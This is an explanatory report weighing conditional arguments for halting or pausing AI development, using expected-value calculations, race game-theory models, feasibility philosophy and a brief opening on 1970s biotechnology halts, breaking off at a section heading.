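# Arguments for halting AI development if it proves harmful, and whether a halt is feasible

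## The form of the argument

Most proposals to halt the development of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on a conditional argument of the form "if AI of a certain kind would be harmful, it should not be built". This is usually superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are working towards it by training ever stronger frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some people who have spent their careers close to that work think the result could kill everyone. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance at about 50% and calls for a pause now. Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Others think, from the same evidence, that a halt would do more harm than good.

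In this report, "halt" means any stop to development. A pause is a halt with a set end, or with a release condition (what someone must show before development may resume) that its proposers expect developers to meet. A ban is a legal prohibition with no set end, while a slowdown lets development continue at a deliberately reduced rate. A proposal's trigger is the finding or event that requires a halt. The feasibility objection is the claim that nobody could achieve, enforce or keep up a halt, even if it would be good. The conditional argument can be sound even if this objection is correct.

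### The premises

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If AI of kind K would cause harm H, it should not be built.
2. AI of kind K would cause harm H.
3. So AI of kind K should not be built.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines must accept the third. The first line alone does not commit anyone to favouring a halt, since a person can accept it and doubt the second. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a sentence in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a halt and adds that "we would stop" if they ceased to believe that safe AI is possible.

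People also agree on the first premise less than they seem to, because they define its terms differently. K might cover every model stronger than today's, or only superintelligence, or only superintelligence that nobody knows how to align (that is, to give the goals its makers intend). The last reading makes the premise nearly a truism and leaves only the second line to dispute. H might be ten thousand deaths or human extinction. "Would cause" doesn't specify how likely the harm has to be.

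The phrase "should not be built" does not specify who has to refrain. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) supports working for a global pause but rejects SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), the view that each safety-minded company must stop alone, whatever its rivals do. Two people can therefore agree that humanity should not build K and disagree about whether a particular engineer should resign.

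The second premise itself depends on a series of claims. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, breaks the usual case for extinction risk into three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals; those goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe; and systems with such goals will probably take control of the future. Grace then lists gaps in each step. For example, an AI might behave like someone who tries to make a supermarket chain profitable without wanting to control the world to do it. Its values might also differ from human values by a tolerably small amount, much as image models learned to draw faces without leaving off the nose. Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, modest doubts about each can greatly weaken the overall conclusion. Giving each step an 80% probability, assuming the previous steps hold, yields 51%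 for all three together, and giving each 50% yields 12.5%.

Grace did not conclude that development should continue. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace calls stopping dangerous AI soon far more important than avoiding too much restraint. The two views are consistent if the first premise does not require certainty, and much depends on what it does require.

### Four versions of the condition

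Proposals differ in what must be true before development has to stop. They also differ in the burden of proof, which determines whether development may continue when neither harm nor safety has been shown.

| Condition | What requires a halt | Result if nobody shows anything |
|---|---|---|
| Harm proved | A demonstration that K would cause H | Development continues |
| Harm probable | An estimated chance of H above some threshold | Depends on the estimate people start with |
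| Safety not proved | The absence of a demonstration that K is safe | Development stops |
| Harm already observed | An actual incident of a given size | Development continues |

The last column matters a great deal because conclusive evidence is scarce. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) thinks that the arguments on both sides are weak because the problem is difficult, and that it would be a mistake to expect a bulletproof argument for or against. If that is right, whoever carries the burden of proof will usually lose, so the choice of condition nearly decides the outcome.

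The dispute is over the threshold when the condition for a halt is "harm probable", and over what counts as proof when it is "safety not proved". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" to go on. Under this condition, the possibility of harm is enough to require builders to justify continuing. Taken literally, though, a demand for proof of safety can never be satisfied. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, hold that every security system eventually fails and that none is 100% secure. A pause that ends only when safety is perfect is therefore a ban. A workable version has to name a tolerable level of risk, which makes it a version of "harm probable" with the burden on the builder.

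"Harm already observed" has the advantage that people can see the trigger. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, recommends lobbying the US federal government for a pause if there is an incident about ten times as severe as one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jurkovic may well be right about the politics, but a rule of stopping after observed harm works only if people survive to apply it. If a faulty medical chatbot injures some patients, the company can withdraw it and improve the next one. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker warn that a single failure with superintelligence may allow no recovery.

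This is why waiting for proof fails when the first harm is irreversible. The most convincing proof that K would cause H is K causing H, and by then the rule can no longer prevent it. Irving expects the basic disputes about AI to stay open until it is too late to change course. The forum post *AI pause the case for ASAP* points out that nobody can stop development the moment they decide it matters, so a halt has to be triggered well before the danger arrives.

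*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models what safety tests could show in advance. It assumes that a system whose true chance of causing catastrophe is r fails each test with probability r. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe therefore passes four times in five, and one with a 10% chance passes nine times in ten, so a single pass hardly distinguishes them. Such tests are useful for identifying clearly terrible systems, but they come nowhere near proving that a system is safe. Because the model assumes how accurate the tests are, it does not show how good real tests are.

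An early trigger could discredit the idea of a pause. A commenter on another forum post, *AI pause can be the best course of action*, imagines campaigners calling for a pause before each new model, with nothing terrible happening each time, until the idea is a laughing stock by the time a pause is needed. *AI pause the case for ASAP* replies that a pause now would make a later one more likely. Neither claim comes with much evidence, but the worry is fair and should be counted among the drawbacks of stopping early.

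### The precautionary principle

In environmental law, the case for acting before there is proof of harm is called the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations Earth Summit in 1992, contains a mild form of it, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This means that waiting for proof is not a sufficient reason to do nothing, but it establishes little else. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, from a meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity, which is the "safety not proved" condition.

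The standard objection to the strong form of the principle is that it forbids too much. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that both regulating and not regulating carry risks, so a rule against taking any serious unproven risk forbids both and gives no guidance. Bostrom's paper gives an AI example, though it doesn't discuss the principle by name. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths, so a halt also puts lives at risk, and nobody has proved it safe.

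In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a narrower principle, adapted from John Rawls. Under it, people should choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only when they cannot assign reliable probabilities, when the worst outcome is intolerable, and when they care little about the gains they would give up by playing safe. Superintelligence fits the first two conditions reasonably well but fits the third badly, at least for anyone who takes the promised medical advances seriously. The principle can therefore justify rejecting the demand for proof, but people must still compare losses with gains.

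### An expected-value test

Suppose building now carries a chance p of a loss L and otherwise brings a gain G. Waiting lowers p by an amount d and costs c, which stands for everything people lose through the delay. The two options come out as follows:

- Building now is worth (1 − p)G − pL.
- Waiting is worth (1 − p + d)G − (p − d)L − c.

Subtracting the first from the second leaves d(G + L) − c. Waiting is better when d(G + L) exceeds c.

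If G = 100, L = 1,000, d = 0.02 and c = 5, in any units, lowering the risk by two percentage points is worth 0.02 × (100 + 1,000) = 22. The cost of delay is 5, so waiting is better by 17. If the loss L is only 100, the same reduction in risk is worth 0.02 × 200 = 4, and building now is better by 1. The two options are equal at L = 150. If L stays at 1,000 but the cost of delay rises to 25, building now is better by 3, and the options are equal at c = 22.

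The decision to delay no longer depends on p, the chance of disaster. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should give the same answer about a delay if they agree on how much it would lower the risk and what would be lost by delaying. This supports *AI pause can be the best course of action*, which rejects the idea that pausing makes sense only when the risk of ruin is above 50%.

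The size of p still matters. It limits d, since no delay can remove more risk than exists, and it helps determine whether to build at all. If never building is worth zero, building is better only when p is below G/(G + L), which is about 9% with the first set of numbers. Supporters of a pause therefore have to show that the delay would reduce the risk, while supporters of a ban have to show that the risk will stay too high.

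People disagree most about d. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the common objection that safety work goes best just before the dangerous system exists, so early delay gains little. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, starts instead from the premise that safety progress takes time, even if AIs do most of the research. The test includes only two options, building now or waiting now. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, adds a third, which is to prepare the means of stopping in case stronger evidence arrives, and calls it "building the brakes". This requires giving up much less than a halt does, and it appeals even to someone who can only guess at d and c.

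The values of G and L depend on whose interests are counted. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that risks of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity to take, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks.

### What delay costs

Bostrom's paper makes the most developed case for a high c. It compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The average person alive has about 40 years left without superintelligence. Bostrom supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence carries a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%.

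The figure is less strange when calculated with the test above. Success adds 1,360 years to a life and failure removes 40, so G/(G + L) is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. The result is this high because the calculation counts only the remaining years of people now alive, which makes the loss small compared with the gain.

The 97% also applies only to a choice between launching today and never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay in the simplest model is (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)] years. Here p₀ is the risk today, r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, it is best to launch at once at a starting risk of 5%, wait about eight months at 20%, and wait more than nine years at Irving's 50%. Even assumptions this favourable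 to building therefore support a long pause for somebody who believes the more alarming estimates.

In later versions of the model, the best wait is shorter. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study the actual system, then slow as they use up the easy gains. If so, the best plan is often to move fast until the capability exists, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom adds that the analysis alone does not imply any particular policy.

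In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the calculation gives no weight to future generations, though Bostrom's earlier work emphasized them. It also assumes that people want long, good lives above nearly everything else, when most would reject even a 1% chance of everyone dying in exchange for living to 1,000. And it never mentions consent, which Haggstrom thinks should come from a solid majority of the world's population. Omitting future people changes the result most, because counting them makes L so much larger that even a tiny d can justify a long wait. Bostrom's paper acknowledges this, citing his 2003 result that very long delays can be best when future people are counted, if the delays lower the risk of extinction.

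Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a worldwide ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also want the benefits of superintelligence. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They grant that sick people would die because of a delay, but argue that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". They say gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI can advance without it, and brain preservation might let some of the dying benefit from better medicine later. They add that nobody has asked the sick whether they want their families to take the risk.

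Much of this reply depends on the second premise. If disaster is nearly certain, an immediate launch fails Bostrom's own threshold, and the two sides have little left to dispute about the sick. If the risk is 10%, "exactly the same people" is false, and the argument has to rely on the other medical routes. Those routes lower c by an uncertain amount, and brain preservation depends on a revival that nobody has achieved.

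A temporary halt might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who decides "not today" day after day. A society could keep putting off a launch in the same way, especially under a single international body with wide discretion. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance of an indefinite ban in practice, and points to existing bans in human genetics that may never end. The most recent version of the argument is economic. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) regards never developing superintelligence as worse than a moderate risk of extinction. wolajacy argues that AI is driven by the long-run improvement of computer chips and a surge of investment, and that a pause would scare off investors and restarting would be hard.

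Grace finds the fear that a halt would be permanent bizarre, and compares it to a person on fire refusing water in case they can never get warm again. If the technology is as valuable as its supporters say, later generations will not forget about it. That seems right as far as motive goes. The genetic bans are a weak parallel, since breaking them would bring far less money and power. wolajacy's premises also support a long delay more directly than a permanent one, because chips would keep improving after the investors left. But a delay of several decades is permanent for most people alive today, and on Bostrom's way of counting, that is nearly all of the loss.

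### A climb to Armageddon

Everything so far takes for granted that safety work makes things safer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that it could make the eventual failure worse. They ask the reader to picture a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her get higher first, so a friend should refuse it. The AI version has four premises:

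1. A safety failure will occur. (The authors suggest counting any event directly responsible for 10,000 or more deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If an action is expected to make things go worse, one should not do it.

It follows that people should not provide AI safety measures. The authors present this as a puzzle, in which the argument appears sound but its conclusion is highly implausible, and they invite readers to say which premise is false.

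The premise that failure is certain rests on three reasons why safety will not keep up with danger. The first is that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. The second is that near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, as when a dart must hit an ever smaller bullseye, while damage requires no aim. The third is that even if safety and danger stay level on average, chance fluctuations will eventually put danger ahead. These are good reasons to expect failure over a long period at a steady level of risk, but they do not make it certain. If the chance of failure is 1% this year and halves every year after, the total chance over all future time stays below 2%. The premise holds only if the yearly risk stops falling at some point, which the dart analogy makes plausible but does not establish.

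The authors note a limit to the second premise. If damage has a maximum, the argument applies only up to the height at which a fall might be fatal. Above that height, chalk delays the climber's fall without making it worse. They doubt that AI has such a maximum, since there may be fates worse than extinction. They also concede that some measures resemble handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber ascend and let her break her fall. With those measures, a fall from higher up may do less damage.

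Some historical evidence supports the third premise. Nielsen calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, was easy to provoke into saying terrible things. Nielsen argues that if ChatGPT had behaved the same way, AI would still be a minor news item, because the training that made ChatGPT well behaved also made it attractive to customers and investors. This is evidence about methods that improve a product, but much weaker evidence about work that only measures danger or gives regulators grounds to refuse a release.

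The argument's weakest point, which the four premises leave unstated, is that it compares outcomes only up to the first failure. The authors discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, where only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack to succeed fifteen times deadlier, but is plainly right, because total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. The authors agree, but reply that with AI the later disasters are not fixed, and that the loss of the village might prompt measures that save the town. So the case against safety work depends on small disasters making people stop or change course; if they continue regardless, forgoing safety work only adds more disasters.

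The climber can also come down, an option the argument omits. If a fall is certain and is worse from higher up, descending is better than climbing, with or without chalk. Cappelen and colleagues mention banning certain kinds of AI research and restricting hardware among the policies that might follow. For anyone who accepts their premises, those policies are a better conclusion than giving up on safety.

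## The reply that someone else will build it

If one company stops building AI, its rivals will keep going. Many people who accept the conditional argument say they carry on because, if they stopped, someone less careful would take their place. Beckers (2017), in *AAAI*, a short paper subtitled "an Argument Against Artificial Intelligence", concludes that humanity should not attempt to create an AI, but that a researcher who agrees may have a duty to keep trying.

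### From humanity to one researcher

The harm in this argument falls on the AI itself. An AI would "supersuffer" if it suffered more than all living people put together, and "may" below means only that the probability is above zero. Slightly condensed, Beckers's twelve premises are:

1. If humanity tries to create an AI, it may succeed.
2. A future AI may have the capacity to supersuffer.
3. The length of an experience that matters is its length for whoever has it. (A fast AI could suffer for years, by its own reckoning, in a few seconds.)
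4. If a being has the capacity for something, that thing may happen to it.
5. The chance of supersuffering, multiplied by its size, far exceeds the pleasure people can expect from AI.
6. An AI's suffering counts as much as a person's.
7. If an agent knows that an act might cause an outcome and that some alternative certainly would not, the agent is responsible if the act does cause it.
8. If all of humanity refrains from trying to create an AI, humanity's acts will certainly never make an AI supersuffer.
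9. Anything humanity does today may cause extreme human suffering in the distant future.
10. Causing suffering deserves more blame than causing the same amount of pleasure deserves praise, and the gap grows with the amount.
11. Supersuffering and equally extreme pleasure are about equally likely.
12. Humanity should minimise the blame it can expect to bear.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that supersuffering is possible, and premises 5 and 6 imply that this possibility outweighs whatever people would gain. A critic might reply that everything humanity does could eventually lead to terrible suffering. Premises 7 to 9 are meant to distinguish AI on the grounds that not creating one is certain to prevent its suffering, while no policy is certain to spare future humans. Premises 10 and 11 address the hope that an AI might feel extreme pleasure instead. Together with premise 12, these premises imply that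 humanity should not attempt to create an AI.

Premise 5 looks the weakest. It applies the expected-value test to a loss so large that nearly any probability is enough to pass. Beckers argues that rejecting the premise would require a very precise estimate of the probability, but accepting it also requires an estimate, because any finite loss has a negligible expected value if its probability is small enough. A strict utilitarian, who weighs pleasure and pain equally, will also reject premise 10.

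Up to this point, Beckers discusses only what humanity should do. The closing section considers what a single researcher should do, and adds the assumption that humanity's long-run chance of building AI does not depend on how many people work on it now. On that assumption, a researcher who resigns has no effect on whether AI arrives and loses any influence over how it does. The people who care least about ethics are also the most likely to stay. Beckers concludes that researchers who take supersuffering seriously have a duty to remain and make it as unlikely as possible. Beckers calls the assumption plausible but does not defend it.

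The "should" does not carry over from humanity to one researcher at premise 8. Unlike one researcher, humanity can ensure that no AI supersuffers, by not building AI. The argument also holds the two to different standards. Humanity has to minimise the blame for what it causes, whereas the researcher has to minimise the chance that the suffering happens at all. If premise 12 applied to the researcher, resigning would look much better, because somebody who has left the field causes nothing. To close that gap, the argument would need a further premise that a person who could have made AI safer, but left, shares the blame.

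The added assumption can also be true only of fairly small changes in the number of people working on AI, because by premise 8 nobody builds it if that number falls to zero. If ten researchers out of 10,000 resign, perhaps nothing happens. But if the argument persuades 5,000 of them and each reasons in this way, all 5,000 stay, although leaving together might have delayed AI for years. The assumption is also about whether AI ever arrives, while much of the case for a halt depends on when it arrives.

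In a later version of *AAAI*, written as a book chapter, Beckers narrows the conclusion to conscious AI and drops the researcher's exception. Researchers must either give up one of the assumptions (that AI could become superintelligent, or that it could suffer) or advocate a ban. The condition for lifting the ban is a method of building conscious AI that is certain to avoid supersuffering, and proof of that may never come. Advocating a ban suits the argument better than staying or resigning, because it addresses everyone who must hold back under premise 8.

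### What a feasibility objection has to show

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that most criticism of a halt concerns whether it could work. Such criticism can refute the claim that people ought to stop only if "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, accepts that "ought" implies "can", and holds that a person can do something if they would tend to succeed if they tried and didn't give up. Joe is so uncaring that he will never try to help his neighbour, but he would succeed if he tried, so he can help and may well have a duty to. The certainty that he won't help doesn't remove that duty, as an inability to help would. Similarly, a board of directors that could end a training run by ordering it is able to stop, so its unwillingness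 to give the order doesn't refute the claim that it ought to.

Some kinds of unwillingness are harder to classify. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood imagines the swimmer Michael Phelps with a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he cannot try to save someone drowning among harmless ones, though he would succeed if he tried. In *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, Wiens similarly objects that Estlund's kind of definition leaves out whatever prevents people from trying. Estlund accepts this consequence, holding that some men may be unable to stand a business meeting with a woman but still ought not to exclude women from meetings.

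In companies the difficulty is usually less fundamental. If a chief executive would be fired the day they announced a halt, and their replacement would resume training, the chief executive cannot halt the company. But the directors and investors can, so "we can't stop" is false when they say it.

Estlund concedes that an institutional proposal is worthless as a proposal if it ignores how people will behave. People's unwillingness to stop can therefore defeat a plan for a halt without showing that they have no duty to stop. Estlund illustrates the difference with Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor owes a journal a book review, but if he accepts the assignment he will never write it. Jackson and Pargetter hold that he ought to accept and write the review, and also that he ought not to accept. These claims are consistent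 if a duty to do two things together does not always imply a duty to do each. Similarly, everybody may have a duty to stop together without each having a duty to stop regardless of what the others do, so Beckers's two conclusions do not contradict each other.

Feasibility also comes in degrees. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, separates a yes-or-no version from a graded one:

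- An outcome O is feasible at all if someone has an action A for which P(O | A) > 0.
- The degree to which it is feasible is P(O | A) for the best action open to anyone.

A yes-or-no definition of feasibility excludes almost nothing, since few political outcomes have a probability of exactly zero. It is more useful to treat feasibility as a matter of degree. If one company's best effort would give a general halt a 1% chance, and a government's best effort would give it a 20% chance, then the halt is 20% feasible overall but only 1% feasible for the company. A low figure is a reason to compare the halt with other plans, but a halt may still be worth attempting if its outcome would be good enough.

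Neither version lets agents count their own reluctance as an obstacle to a halt. A company judging how feasible a halt is must assume that it tries to stop, but it may count its rivals' reluctance. This makes the reply persuasive, but it also means any company can use it. Each of five companies could cite the other four as an obstacle, even if all five were able to stop.

The word "humanity" raises a further problem. Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if it has some way of making decisions together. A fruit-pickers' union can pick a vineyard's grapes before they rot, but enough strangers to do the same job may not be able to if they are scattered and some are unwilling. Southwood likewise points out that a group may be unable to act together even if every member could do their part. Humanity is much more like the strangers than the union, so the best feasibility objection to a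 halt is that nobody can organise the people who would have to stop. Supporting that objection requires evidence about institutions.

When one company is asked to stop, the reply that "someone else will build it" is a prediction that stopping would achieve nothing or make things worse. It isn't an objection about feasibility, since the company can plainly stop. Whether the prediction is right depends on what others would do in response.

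### A race between two developers

Take two developers, each of which can race or stop. A safe win is worth 10, losing the race costs 5, and a catastrophe costs each of them 100 whoever causes it. If both stop, each gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Let q₁ be the chance of catastrophe with one racer and q₂ the chance with two. The expected payoffs are:

- racing alone: 10(1 − q₁) − 100q₁
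- stopping while the other races: −5(1 − q₁) − 100q₁
- racing together: 2.5(1 − q₂) − 100q₂, where 2.5 is the average of 10 and −5

| Chance of catastrophe: one racer / two | Race alone | Both stop | Both race | Stop while the other races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 4.5 | 0 | −7.75 | −9.75 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 10% / 11% | −1 | 0 | −8.78 | −14.5 | Do what the other does |
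| 10% / 20% | −1 | 0 | −18 | −14.5 | Stop, whatever the other does |

At 5% and 10%, a developer whose rival stops gets 4.5 by racing and 0 by stopping. If the rival races, the developer gets −7.75 by racing and −9.75 by stopping. Both therefore race and get −7.75, although each would get 0 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes it to supporters of racing, then disputes the payoffs. At 10% and 11%, each developer stops if it expects the other to stop and races if it expects the other to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. At 10% and 20%, each developer does best by stopping, even if the other races.

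Only the danger differs from row to row, while the prizes and penalties stay the same. Since nobody knows the true danger, which game the developers play depends on what they believe about it. A disagreement about whether a halt is feasible may therefore be a disagreement about the second premise of the conditional argument.

One confident developer is enough to start a race, even if the other would rather stop. Suppose one believes the top row and the other the middle row. The first races whatever the second does. The second would gladly stop if the first did, but it sees that the first won't. It therefore races too, because it expects −8.78 from racing and −14.5 from stopping alone.

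In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Amodei agreed, saying "I would prefer that." Hassabis's answer suggests the middle row, but Amodei's fits all three rows, because even in a prisoner's dilemma each side prefers both stopping to both racing.

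Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that a larger shared catastrophe does not deter anyone, which seems to contradict the table. In Tan's model, the developer who deploys first and the one who follows bear the same expected loss, so the loss cancels when either compares the two positions. The same thing happens in the game above if q₁ equals q₂ and the rival is certain to race. The developer then compares an average of 2.5 with −5 and can ignore the 100. Tan's result therefore depends on assuming that the rival will race regardless and that a second racer adds no danger. With q₁ at 10%, a developer whose rival is racing does better by not joining once q₂ passes about 16.6%.

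Roussel and colleagues calculate when each of two states would pause rather than race, assuming that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with the lower of their settings for technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that each state pauses if the other does once a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues judge the room for a halt to be limited at present but growing as states take the danger more seriously. However, their "pause" is closer to careful development than to a halt, since a pausing state still beats an evenly matched racing state about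 18% of the time.

Real developers can also watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If they see each other's decisions immediately, they never go past the point at which each would stop if its rival did. If news of a stop travels too slowly, or each firm thinks it too likely that its rival will never stop, the firms can keep each other racing forever, which makes disaster certain. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first.

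In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and resume, and the same three cases appear. Only racing is stable at low risk, both racing and restraint are stable at intermediate risk, and only restraint is stable at high risk. Firms in this model lose only profits in a disaster, so executives who also care about staying alive would have more reason to hold back. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build a lead before anyone reacts.

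### More teams and more information

In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner receives a payoff of 1 and every other team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If it causes a disaster, every team receives 0. At e = 1, a rival's success is therefore as bad for the losing team as a disaster.

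Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose. For μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team has a smaller chance of winning and therefore less to lose by cutting precautions. Information does harm because teams use it to decide when to take risks, and a team that knows it is weak gives up safety to compensate. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so a leader with a close rival takes hardly any precautions.

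Both results have exceptions. Extra teams can reduce the danger if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, since only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. Public information can also be safer than private information when capability matters little and enmity is low. At μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, two teams face a 67% chance of disaster if all capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. Recent work mostly supports the worry that more teams add danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

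Armstrong and colleagues get their alarming numbers by treating disaster as no worse than the victory of one's worst enemy. On their scale, the payoffs in the two-developer game amount to an enmity (e) of only 15/110, or about 0.14. With two teams, public capabilities and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 67% at e = 1 and 13% at e = 0.14. So in their model, too, disaster is much less likely when developers believe that a catastrophe would be far worse than losing.

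Teams in the model also choose their precautions once and cannot stop. That explains why openness looks harmful here and mostly helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's work. A team takes more risks if it learns that its rival is close and can only adjust its precautions, but a team that can see a rival slow down has a reason to slow down too.

### "Better us than them"

Beckers advises the ethical researcher that if somebody is going to build dangerous AI, it should be people who worry about it. People often defend careful companies with the same argument. It can be correct, but only if the careful builder meets demanding conditions.

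Suppose a rival working alone would build AI with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a careful company could build it with a 5% chance. If the company joins the race with an even chance of winning and nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 7.5%. But competition makes both sides hurry. If hurrying adds three percentage points to each side's risk, the overall risk is 10.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. Entering reduces the risk only if competition adds less than w(r − c), where w is the careful company's chance of winning, r is the rival's risk and c is its own. In this example the limit is 2.5 points. Because precautions take time, w is probably below one half, and at w = 0.2 the limit is one point.

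The reply also holds only if the rival would build the AI anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, the careful builder helps to create the danger it cites. This matters most between states, where each side's main reason for having an AI programme is that the other has one.

Winning must also end the race. If the careful company builds its system first at 5% risk and its rival still builds one at 10%, the combined risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%, which is higher than the 10% risk if only the rival had built. The careful company therefore needs a way to stop or protect against everyone behind it, and it should be able to name it.

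A builder that starts out careful may not stay careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams have identical values, and their precautions depend on their position in the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which players' unsafe choices depended on their position, their opponent's behaviour and the momentum of the first round. The experimental findings are suggestive at best, because they came from exploratory analysis of a short, artificial game in which players put only themselves at risk. Still, a company that means to remain careful must be prepared to lose the race, and it is more believable if it has said in advance what would make it drop out.

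Finally, the builder has to be right about being safer, and when two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong. Tan calculates that this belief adds D(π₁ − π₂) to a builder's incentive to deploy first, where D is the cost of a catastrophe, π₁ is the builder's estimate of its own chance of success and π₂ is its estimate of the rival's. With D = 100, a builder that puts its own chance at 95% and its rival's at 90% gains an extra incentive of 5, half the value of a safe win in the two-developer game. If D is 1,000, the extra incentive is 50. Among builders who believe they are safer than their rivals, those most afraid of catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to hurry.

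Even a builder that meets all these conditions has this defence only while the rival remains, so the defence is not a reason to oppose a halt that would stop the rival too.

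## Two halts before AI: recombinant DNA and biological weapons

Some people in the AI industry think a universal halt is impossible because someone will always build a technology this useful. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argues that AI agents able to replace human workers "will inevitably be created". Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, quotes this claim and disputes it. Two halts in the 1970s test that kind of claim. Biologists around the world put off some recombinant DNA experiments, and governments banned biological weapons. As far as anyone knows, the biologists kept to their halt. The Soviet Union broke the weapons ban on a huge scale, but the ban still did some good.

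### The recombinant DNA moratorium

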